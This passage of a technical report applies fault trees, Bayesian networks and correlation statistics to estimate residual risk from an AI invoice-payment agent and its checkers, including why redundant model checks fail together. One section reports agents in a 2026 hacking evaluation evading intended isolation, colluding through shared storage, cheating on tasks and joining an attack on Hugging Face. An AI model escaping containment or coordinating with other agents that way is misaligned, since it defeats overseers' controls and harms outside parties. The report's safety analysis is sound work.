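Engineers can also apply importance sampling to the inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues examined failures on school arithmetic problems that current models nearly always solve. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers, and took each model's majority answer over several attempts.

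The remaining failures were very unevenly spread, most strikingly in three problems. In one, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the recipe called for one cup of water, because the model introduced an unnecessary unit conversion. In another, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the third, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when the area was 35. Taking a majority vote over more answers increased the concentration, because voting removes occasional slips but not systematic failures.

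Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which values were risky, tested those values more often, and weighted the results by each value's actual frequency. In the best case, this reduced the number of test questions needed for the same precision 156-fold. The next largest reduction was about 17-fold, and the number barely fell where failures were spread widely. Most estimates had relative standard errors of a few percent or less, but they drew on a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question, so they leave out any failure too rare to appear in that pool.

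The payment company could use this approach even with a rented model, because it needs to control only the choice of test invoices. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is handwritten, and F occurs on 1% of those and never on the rest. The overall probability of F is 0.00001, so a test of 3,000 random invoices would have only about a 3% chance of revealing it. If half of the 3,000 are handwritten, the company can expect about 15 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 15 × 0.002 / 3,000 = 0.00001.

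Keeping the other half of the tests for ordinary invoices protects against a wrong guess about where failures occur. The estimate also depends on knowing how common handwritten invoices are. If they actually make up one invoice in 500, the true probability is twice the estimate.

### One prompt or all users' prompts

Steering, retraining and weighted ensembles each estimate f(x) for one fixed prompt. A basic event in a fault tree normally covers all the prompts that arrive during the year, so its probability must be estimated from the average Σ_x q(x) f(x), which can be very different from f(x) for any one prompt. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording.

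The company could draw invoices at random from the operational profile, estimate f(x) for each and average the results. This works if the sample includes enough of the invoices that contribute most of the risk. In the extrapolation example, most of the risk came from invoices beyond the one-in-1,000 level, so an average over 1,000 random invoices would usually be several times too low, even if every f(x) were measured perfectly. The company could improve the estimate by extrapolating from the highest values or by testing suspect types of invoice more often.

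Angell and colleagues tried a related calculation for the riskiest prompt. They used the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the chance that the highest f(x) among a set of the others would exceed a threshold. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so nearly every question probably had some versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder. The highest f(x) is also the wrong number for an ordinary basic event, whose probability is the average f(x) across inputs. An invoice with a failure probability of 0.065 adds very little to that average if only one in a million invoices is like it.

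Some basic events do need f(x) for a single prompt. If the agent runs the same instruction on the same kind of data every night, that prompt is effectively the whole operational profile. An attacker can also choose the riskiest prompt and repeat it. If f(x) is 0.001 and nothing blocks repeated attempts, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, however rarely ordinary users send that prompt.

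### A rough estimate in each representation

Suppose the company adopts the figure of 1.3 in a million for F, but the true value could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. This uncertainty doesn't affect a Boolean model, because {F} remains a minimal cut set throughout that range. For the same reason, the model can't show whether training that made F 1,000 times rarer was worth the money.

A fault tree needs a single probability for each failure. With 1.3 in a million, the tree's total rises from six wrong payments a year to 7.3. The low and high ends of the range give totals of 6.1 and 19. An analyst can run the tree three times to show this spread, but the tree doesn't represent how likely each total is.

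The choice of the single number also affects the total. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.3 in a million and 90% of its probability within a factor of 10 either way, the mean is 3.5 in a million. An analyst who wants the expected number of wrong payments should enter the mean, which brings the total to 9.5. If the uncertainty is a factor of 100, the mean is about 50 times the median. The total then depends mainly on the shape the analyst assumes for the upper end of the distribution, where there is the least evidence.

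Probabilistic risk propagation keeps the whole distribution. With the factor of ten, it gives about a 7% chance that F will add more than ten wrong payments a year on average, which the single figure of 7.3 does not show. A symmetrical range may still be too optimistic, because missed failure regions usually make an estimate too low and cannot be detected from the observed weights. The analyst can extend the distribution upwards to allow for this, or repeat the estimate with a differently altered model to see whether new kinds of failure appear.

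A Bayesian network can also represent the concentration of failures if the analyst links F to whether the invoice is handwritten, just as the earlier network linked errors to hard invoices. A fault tree can give the same total by splitting F into one basic event for handwritten invoices and another for the rest, but the analyst must recalculate both events' probabilities when the mix of invoices changes.

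## Failures that occur together across model calls

A common way to guard against a rare failure is to call the model again, or to have a second model check the first. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two calls gives the probability that both fail only if the calls fail independently, and calls that process the same invoice, for example, rarely do. An analyst who multiplies them anyway can make even a mediocre model seem extremely reliable.

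### Two calls on the same input

Suppose 1% of invoices are confusing, and the agent gets each of those wrong with probability 0.1 but never gets the others wrong. One call then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two calls on the same invoice both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, because both can fail only if the invoice is confusing. This is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying 0.001 by itself. In a year of a million payments, the company should expect 100 double failures instead of one.

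The size of the mistake depends on how much the failure probability varies between inputs. Let p be the agent's failure probability on an invoice drawn at random from the operational profile, and let E[p] be its average, here 0.001. If the two calls have nothing in common except the invoice, both fail on it with probability p², so over all invoices the probability is E[p²]. The variance of p, which measures how widely p spreads around its average, is

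Var(p) = E[(p − E[p])²] = E[p²] − E[p]²

and therefore

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

The first term is the analyst's product, 0.000001. The second is the part that the product leaves out, 0.000099.

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the variance of p is zero, meaning every invoice is equally hard. The opposite extreme is an agent that always misreads credit notes laid out like bills and gets everything else right. Its p is either 0 or 1 for each invoice, so p² equals p, and a second call prevents no errors. Variance can't be negative, so calling the same model again never helps more than multiplication predicts.

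Two different models can fail together less often than two calls to the same model. If their failure probabilities on an invoice are p and r, both fail with probability E[pr] = E[p]E[r] + Cov(p, r). The covariance is positive if the same invoices tend to be hard for both models. If invoices that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

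Researchers usually report a correlation instead. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both fail as

P(both) = P_1 P_2 + ρ √(P_1(1 − P_1) P_2(1 − P_2))

where P_1 and P_2 are the overall failure probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the failures. In the example, ρ is only about 0.1, which sounds weak but makes double failures 100 times as common. If each call failed a fifth of the time, the same correlation would raise the joint probability only from 0.04 to 0.056. Multiplying is therefore most misleading for rare failures, which are the ones that engineers most want redundancy to prevent.

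### A shared probability that nobody knows exactly

The identity also applies when the analyst is unsure of the failure probability. Suppose two checkers run on the same model, and the company thinks the model's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. Whichever rate is correct applies to both checkers, so the chance that both miss an error is (0.01² + 0.09²)/2 = 0.0041. Squaring the average rate of 0.05 gives only 0.0025, which is too low by the variance of the rate, 0.0016.

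In a Monte Carlo calculation, the computer should therefore draw the miss rate once per run and use it for both checkers. Drawing a separate value for each would give 0.0025 again.

The gap between E[p²] and E[p]² grows with the analyst's uncertainty about p. If the analyst describes a rare failure's probability with a log-normal distribution that has 90% of its weight within a factor of ten of the median, E[p²] is about seven times E[p]². With a factor of 100, it is about 2,500 times. More testing reduces the variance that comes from this uncertainty, but not the variance that comes from some invoices being more confusing than others.

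### A checker that misses the agent's own mistakes

The payment company measured the checker's miss rate of 0.05 on planted errors. Suppose it tests the checker on the agent's real mistakes and finds that the checker misses half of them. When staff plant an error by changing a digit at random, the proposal plainly contradicts the invoice. The agent's own mistakes are more likely to come from something on the invoice that is easy to misread, and a checker that reads the same invoice can misread it the same way.

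With this figure, the probability of a wrong payment through the AI path is

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005

The company should expect 50 wrong payments a year from this path instead of five. The one from the payee record brings the total to 51, compared with six in the original fault tree, even though the agent is still wrong once in 1,000 proposals and the checker still misses one planted error in 20.

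The earlier Bayesian network, in which hard invoices affected both components, predicted only 14 wrong payments from the AI path, with the checker missing 14% of the agent's errors. The 50% rate implies that the agent and checker share causes of error other than poor scans. For example, both might mistake a supplier's old account number, printed in a footer, for the current one.

To measure the checker's miss rate of 0.5, the company needs a sample of the agent's mistakes that doesn't depend on the checker. If the sample included only mistakes found because the checker stopped them, the measured miss rate would be zero. Auditors could draw proposals at random before the check and compare them with the invoices by hand. They would have to examine about 100,000 proposals to find 100 mistakes. If the checker had missed 50 of those, a 95% interval for its miss rate would still run from about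 0.4 to 0.6.

### Adding a shared cause to each model

In a Boolean model, the analyst can merge events that share a cause. If one misleading invoice can produce both A and B, a single event S replaces the pair, and the minimal cut set {A, B, C} shrinks to {S, C}. This shows, without any numbers, that the checker may give no protection, leaving the payee rule as the only safeguard. But the model is the same whether the agent and the checker share half their errors or one in 10,000. A strict analyst could also find a shared cause, such as a power supply, for almost any two components and merge everything.

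A fault tree can keep S as a separate basic event with its own probability. If S always defeats the checker, and the checker misses 5% of the agent's other mistakes, then S has to account for about 474 of the agent's 1,000 mistakes a year. The checker passes all 474, plus 26 of the remaining 526, for the 500 it was found to miss. The tree now has three cut sets. S and C together contribute about 47 wrong payments a year; the agent's other mistakes with B and C contribute about three; and D contributes about one.

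For identical components, engineers often use the beta-factor model. If each component fails with probability Q, and a share β of that probability comes from a cause that disables both, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, which is close to the true figure for two calls on the same invoice. Nearly all of the total comes from the common cause, so making the separate failures rarer would barely reduce it.

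The beta-factor model assumes that the common cause disables every component, however many there are. A Bayesian network can instead include a shared parent node, here whether the invoice is confusing, and treat the calls as failing independently once its value is known. The probability that all k calls fail is then 0.01 × 0.1^k. The table compares the three calculations when each call has the same overall failure probability.

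| Calls that all fail | Independent | Beta factor of 0.1 | Shared parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10^−6 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 |
| 3 | 10^−9 | 10^−4 | 10^−5 |
| 5 | 10^−15 | 10^−4 | 10^−7 |

The last two columns agree for two calls but differ by a factor of 1,000 for five, so a test with two calls can't show which is right. If the model gets some invoices wrong every time, the beta factor is more accurate, and further calls waste money. If confusing invoices only make a mistake more likely, each extra call still helps.

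Nuclear engineers have more detailed models for groups of three or more components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe one that American plants commonly use. It divides failure events by how many components failed together from the same cause:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here m is the number of redundant components and n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of them failed. For one category of pump failure, α_2 is about 0.011, so roughly one failure event in 94 disables two pumps. α_2 is higher for some causes, including design errors (0.015) and environmental conditions (0.035).

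Plants have fewer and fewer events from which to estimate these numbers. The records that Ma and colleagues use contain about 33 common-cause events a year for 1997 to 2001 and about three a year for 2017 to 2020. The payment company's task is easier because it can run three checkers on the same known mistakes and count how many get past one, two or all three.

### Bounds for unknown dependence

A company may know how often each of two safeguards fails but not how often they fail together. For any two events,

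max(0, P_1 + P_2 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(P_1, P_2)

Two models can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would fail together 0.5% of the time, but the true rate could be anything up to 5%.

Suppose the checker's miss rate of 0.05 and the payee rule's miss rate of 0.1 are both correct for the agent's own mistakes, but nobody knows whether the two checks miss the same ones. Between none and 5% of those mistakes then get past both checks, so the AI path sends between zero and 50 wrong payments a year. If the company also distrusts the 0.05 because it came from planted errors, it can rely only on the rule's 0.1, and the upper bound rises to 100.

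Dependence matters much less at an OR gate. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never below the largest single probability and never above the sum. If two paths have probabilities of five in a million and one in a million, the probability that at least one occurs is between five and six in a million, however the paths depend on each other. An analyst with limited time should therefore check for dependence at the AND gates first.

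When failures occur together, a voting gate can let through more errors than a single checker would. Three checkers that each miss 5% of errors, with at least two needed to stop a payment, would let through 0.725% of errors if their misses were independent. In the worst case they let through 7.5%. This happens if every error that any checker misses is missed by exactly two of them, with each pair missing 2.5% of all errors.

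Measuring how often each pair of components fails together doesn't determine how often three or more do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this old statistical result to language models. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the agent's mistakes, and every pair misses exactly a quarter together, as independent checkers would. The share that all three miss could still be zero or a quarter. If it is zero, all three checkers catch a quarter of the mistakes, and each pair misses a different quarter that the third checker catches. If it is a quarter, each checker also misses a different quarter that the other two catch. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, so the company has to count the triple failures directly.

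### Programs that separate teams wrote

Engineers encountered this problem in ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

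The versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those tests. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a particular version from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all 323. If those two had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3.

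Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle they form either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

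They caution that the result concerns one small program and doesn't prove that N-version programming is useless. But the result does show that developing versions separately is not evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most critical systems.

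### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models have more in common than those students did, including much of their training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong on a question from the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

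Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they aren't joint failure probabilities. They matter for a system that compares two answers. If two models read an invoice and give different wrong account numbers, ordinary code can detect the mismatch and hold the payment. If both models fail on one invoice in 10,000 and give the same wrong number in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses six errors in 100,000 invoices.

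Chen measured how often all the models in a large group fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers available in June 2026. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The underestimation grew with the size of the group, from none for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for 67.

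A simple formula explains the pattern. If a share π of questions defeats every model, and each model fails independently with probability a on the rest, the probability that m models all fail is

π + (1 − π)a^m

With π = 0.05 and a = 0.2, two models both fail 8.8% of the time. Ten models all fail 5% of the time, and adding more, even up to 1,000, does not noticeably lower that rate.

The 17 problems need checking before anyone treats them as shared failures of the models. A mistake in the answer key, or a grading program that rejects a valid way of writing the answer, would also make all 67 models appear wrong. The best model scored only 84% on the set, which is low for the models of mid-2026, and Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. A company running its own tests should have someone read every case in which all the models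 fail.

Other tasks gave similar results, though with few failures to count. All 18 models failed on five of 63 hard programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code. For each graduate-level science question, at least one model chose the right answer when the format was multiple-choice, which allows correct guesses. When 79 of these questions required a free response, all the models were wrong on ten. A panel of five language models graded those responses, so shared errors among the graders could have affected the count.

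Such panels are themselves a common safeguard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models are now old, but the design is informative. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

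k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8% and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. Giving more weight to the better judges closed very little of that gap.

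Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these errors are only disagreements with the majority. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99 votes.

For the fault tree, the company needs the share of the agent's mistakes that every judge on the panel misses. An analyst can't use "two effective votes" in its place, because that figure summarises average correlation, and two panels with the same figure could differ greatly in how often every judge misses a serious error.

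### What a different model, prompt or check gains

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to vary two calls, but it does very little to make their failures independent. In Kohli's study, the panel remained equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.17 independent votes after new wording, a different order of labels or a higher temperature. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94.

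Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied N-version programming with 12 language models in place of student programmers. The models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt. A majority vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. The table shows how this percentage changed when all five solutions shared a model, a programming language or a kind of prompt.

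| Factor | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models was the most useful change, but the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the strongest model alone reached 0.98. A company with one excellent model and several ordinary ones may do better using the excellent model alone than having them all vote.

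The solutions failed together more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The score for shared failure was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, but the score also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. The corresponding correlations differ less, at roughly 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same mistake.

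Chen also found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one. When the models were of unequal quality, the vote was usually worse than the best model's own answer, because two weaker models could outvote it.

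A model from a different developer is therefore a better choice of checker than a second call to the same model, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of these shared errors came from the product P_1 P_2, which a lower correlation doesn't affect. A more accurate checker would reduce both this product and the term that depends on correlation.

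For rarer failures, the product of the two failure rates is negligible and the correlation matters more. If two models each fail once in 1,000 calls, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from about 360 to 260 per million. That reduction is useful, but 260 is still far more than the one per million obtained by multiplying the failure rates. A correlation measured on common mistakes may also differ for rare ones.

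Choosing models by how they write may work slightly better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how much a compression program could shorten their combined responses. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those selected to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. After controlling for the compression measure, differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors.

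Checks that don't use a language model can avoid its misreadings. Nogueira and colleagues ran three basic tests on every program before any vote, and these removed 40.8% of the solutions. To use invented figures for the payment company, a new checker from another developer might miss 40% of the agent's mistakes instead of 50%, which would reduce the AI path from 50 wrong payments to 40. Ordinary code that compares each amount and payee with the purchase order might instead stop 80% of the 50 wrong payments, leaving ten. The code would lose its advantage if it used a purchase order number that the agent had misread.

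Code can also catch some shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error, and the code can detect it without knowing which claim is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The check finds those six shared errors but misses the other four, where both models rejected the true claim and so neither contradicted itself.

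Human reviewers may be more independent than models, but the evidence is weak. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same three sets of items. For each item, the calculation drew ten labels at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, so it couldn't detect habits that particular reviewers share. The correct answers also came from that pool, which favours the human panels.

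### Agents that communicate

All these calculations treat shared failures as the result of something the calls have in common, such as a confusing invoice or similar training. But calls can also fail together because one influences another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two causes, using "monoculture collapse" for similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

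An extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, based its account on the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them.

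The agents communicated through a server they could install software packages from. The server didn't hide one agent's activity from the others, and agents could leave messages by creating folders in its storage. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. This was the usual kind of shared difficulty, which could have led many agents to cheat separately. But METR found that the group reached results no agent could have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

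The identity E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p) doesn't cover agents that send each other messages, because it assumes that the calls are independent once the input is fixed. If a company tested each agent alone, measured how p varies across tasks and calculated the chance of many failures at once, the result would still leave out the effect of the messages. A test of 1,200 communicating agents also provides much less evidence than 1,200 separate trials.

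In a Boolean model, the analyst can treat all agents that can write to the same storage as one component that may fail as a whole. A fault tree can include an open channel between agents as a basic event, with a probability that depends on how carefully engineers have looked for such a channel. In a Bayesian network, an arrow can run from one agent's output to another's input, with a separate copy of each variable for every round of messages.

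If the payment system's checker sees the agent's written reasons as well as the proposed payment, a sentence such as "account number confirmed with the supplier" could lead it to pass a mistake that it would otherwise have stopped. The company can measure this effect by running the checker on the same wrong proposals with and without the reasons. If it misses more of them with the reasons, it should receive only the invoice and the payment details.

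## Adding up residual risk and deciding on deployment

To decide whether to use its agent, the payment company needs a failure probability that allows for shared causes, but it also has to know how often the system will run, what each kind of failure costs and how much risk to accept.

### From one call to a year of payments

If the agent makes four model calls for each payment, and an error in any of them spoils the result, a failure probability of 0.00025 per call gives about 0.001 per payment. An analyst who entered the per-call figure in the fault tree would underestimate the probability of event A by a factor of four.

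For n payments that each go wrong with probability p, the expected number of wrong payments is np. If they go wrong independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The table applies this to the original fault tree, where p is six in a million, and to the system whose checker misses half of the agent's own mistakes, where p is 51 in a million.

| Period | Payments | Expected, p = 6 in a million | At least one | Expected, p = 51 in a million | At least one |
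|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,740 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.14 | 13% |
| Month | 83,333 | 0.5 | 39% | 4.25 | 98.6% |
| Year | 1,000,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 51 | nearly 100% |

Either system would probably send no wrong payments in a one-day pilot. Over a year, both are almost certain to send at least one, so that probability no longer distinguishes them and the company should compare the expected number of wrong payments instead.

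Clustering changes the chance of at least one wrong payment but not the expected number. If the agent saves a wrong account number in its notes and uses it ten times before anyone notices, an average of six wrong payments a year means an average of 0.6 such episodes. The chance of a year with no wrong payments is 55%, compared with 0.2% if the errors are independent.

Exposure also differs between the supplier and its customers. At the higher rate, a supplier that sells the same agent to 200 companies of this size should expect 10,200 wrong payments a year across all of them, while each customer should expect only 51.

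### Adding hazards of different severity

Counting failures measures residual risk only when the failures are about equally bad. Otherwise, the analyst can multiply the expected number of each kind of failure by its average harm and add the results. The harm values here are invented.

| Event | Expected per year | Average cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment goes out | 51 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
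| Staff redo a stopped payment | 950 | $20 | $19,000 |
| Thief uses the agent to empty the account | 0.001 | $20 million | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $90,000 |

The theft contributes more to the expected loss than the 950 stopped payments, although it happens once in 1,000 years on average. A fixed limit of $50,000 a day would reduce the expected loss from theft to $50 a year, provided someone noticed the theft within a day.

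Expected losses can be added across hazards even when the hazards depend on one another, but adding percentiles can give the wrong total. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 4% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. The 95th percentile of a loss is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, so it is zero for each hazard alone. But there is a 7.8% chance that at least one of them occurs, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is $1 million. A manager who approved each hazard separately on its 95th percentile would miss this risk.

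Ziosi and colleagues find that, under their safety frameworks, AI developers mostly decide on risks individually, and the criteria for accepting the total risk are absent or implicit. If a developer accepted ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 9.6%.

Harms of different kinds are harder to add. A wrong payment and a leak of suppliers' bank details have no common unit until someone decides how many dollars a leak is worth, and it is harder still to put a dollar value on discrimination or a loss of public trust. Established risk management offers weighted sums and a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a higher risk in one place is acceptable if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. Both depend on weights that can't be measured. A company that can't defend its weights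 can keep a separate total for each kind of harm, but it must then decide whether one unacceptable total is enough to stop the deployment. Ziosi and colleagues consider that question unsettled for advanced AI.

### Why small cut sets can't simply be dropped

A large fault tree can have so many minimal cut sets that software discards those below a chosen probability. Suppose the company expands its tree to 100 basic events, each with a probability of 0.001. There are 161,700 ways to choose three of them. If one in ten of these combinations is a minimal cut set, the tree has 16,170 cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each. Together they contribute about 16 in a million, or 16 wrong payments a year. A cutoff of one in 100 million would discard all of them.

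The analyst can multiply the number of discarded sets by the cutoff to get an upper bound on the probability omitted from the tree. If that bound is large compared with the total, the cutoff is too high.

The bound can be worthless if failures are dependent. With a beta factor of 0.1, each of these sets would have a probability of about one in 10,000 instead of one in a billion, so analysts should add shared causes before they discard any sets.

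A rare cut set may also lead to a much worse loss than the others. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists that the calculation include the extremes even if their probabilities look small. People who ignored a rare scenario have sometimes defended themselves after the disaster by saying it wasn't likely enough to consider. She argues that an organisation that ignores a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly.

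### When the mean and the 95th percentile disagree

The company has to choose among three agents. It has used the first for years, so it knows the losses well. The second makes fewer mistakes on ordinary invoices, but nobody has tested it on foreign ones, and it may do badly on them. The third has direct access to the bank.

| Agent | Loss in a year | Mean | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
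|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45,000 to $75,000, all equally likely | $60,000 | $73,500 | $74,250 |
| Second | $20,000 (90%) or $200,000 (10%) | $38,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Third | $10,000 (98%) or $5 million (2%) | $109,800 | $10,000 | $2,006,000 |

A manager who wants the lowest mean picks the second agent, but one who requires the 95th percentile to be under $100,000 rejects it and accepts the first. The third agent also meets this requirement, and even has the lowest 95th percentile, because its disaster has a 2% chance and the size of a loss with less than a 5% chance doesn't affect the 95th percentile.

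The last column, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, does reflect the disaster. But it is only as accurate as the 2% estimate, and that part of the distribution usually has the least data.

Paté-Cornell considers expected loss insufficient for risk-averse decision-makers, who give extra weight to extreme outcomes. A company with $3 million in reserves could survive any year with the first two agents but not a bad year with the third. She also wants analysts to keep their estimates separate from attitudes to risk. If an analyst raises a probability without saying so because the outcome is frightening, the manager can't tell how likely the outcome is.

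### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All these totals assume that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really a conditional one. If X is the bad event and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, the calculation gives P(X | A), and the probability of the event is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

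Suppose engineers write permission code that should stop the agent from overwriting account numbers (event F), and estimate that F now has a probability of 0.000001 per invoice. There is a 1% chance that they are wrong, perhaps because one of the agent's tools bypasses the permissions. In that case F would have a probability of 0.001. Then

P(F) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The answer is 11 times the engineers' estimate, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. If they had claimed that F was impossible, which is what leaving it out of a Boolean model implies, the first term would be zero, but P(F) would still be 0.00001.

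At a million invoices a year, a probability of 0.000011 per invoice means 11 overwritten account numbers on average, but the actual number will almost never be close to 11. It will be about one if the engineers are right and about 1,000 if they are wrong. The 95th percentile is three overwrites. Because a flaw in the analysis would affect every invoice, the chance of at least one overwrite in the year is about 64%. Treating the 0.000011 as independent from invoice to invoice would put that chance at almost 100%.

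Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to P(not A). One statistical model estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. Ord and colleagues also cite a study that found errors, mostly from rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These figures support a P(not A) well above one in a million, but they don't establish its value for hazard analyses because none of them comes from hazard analyses.

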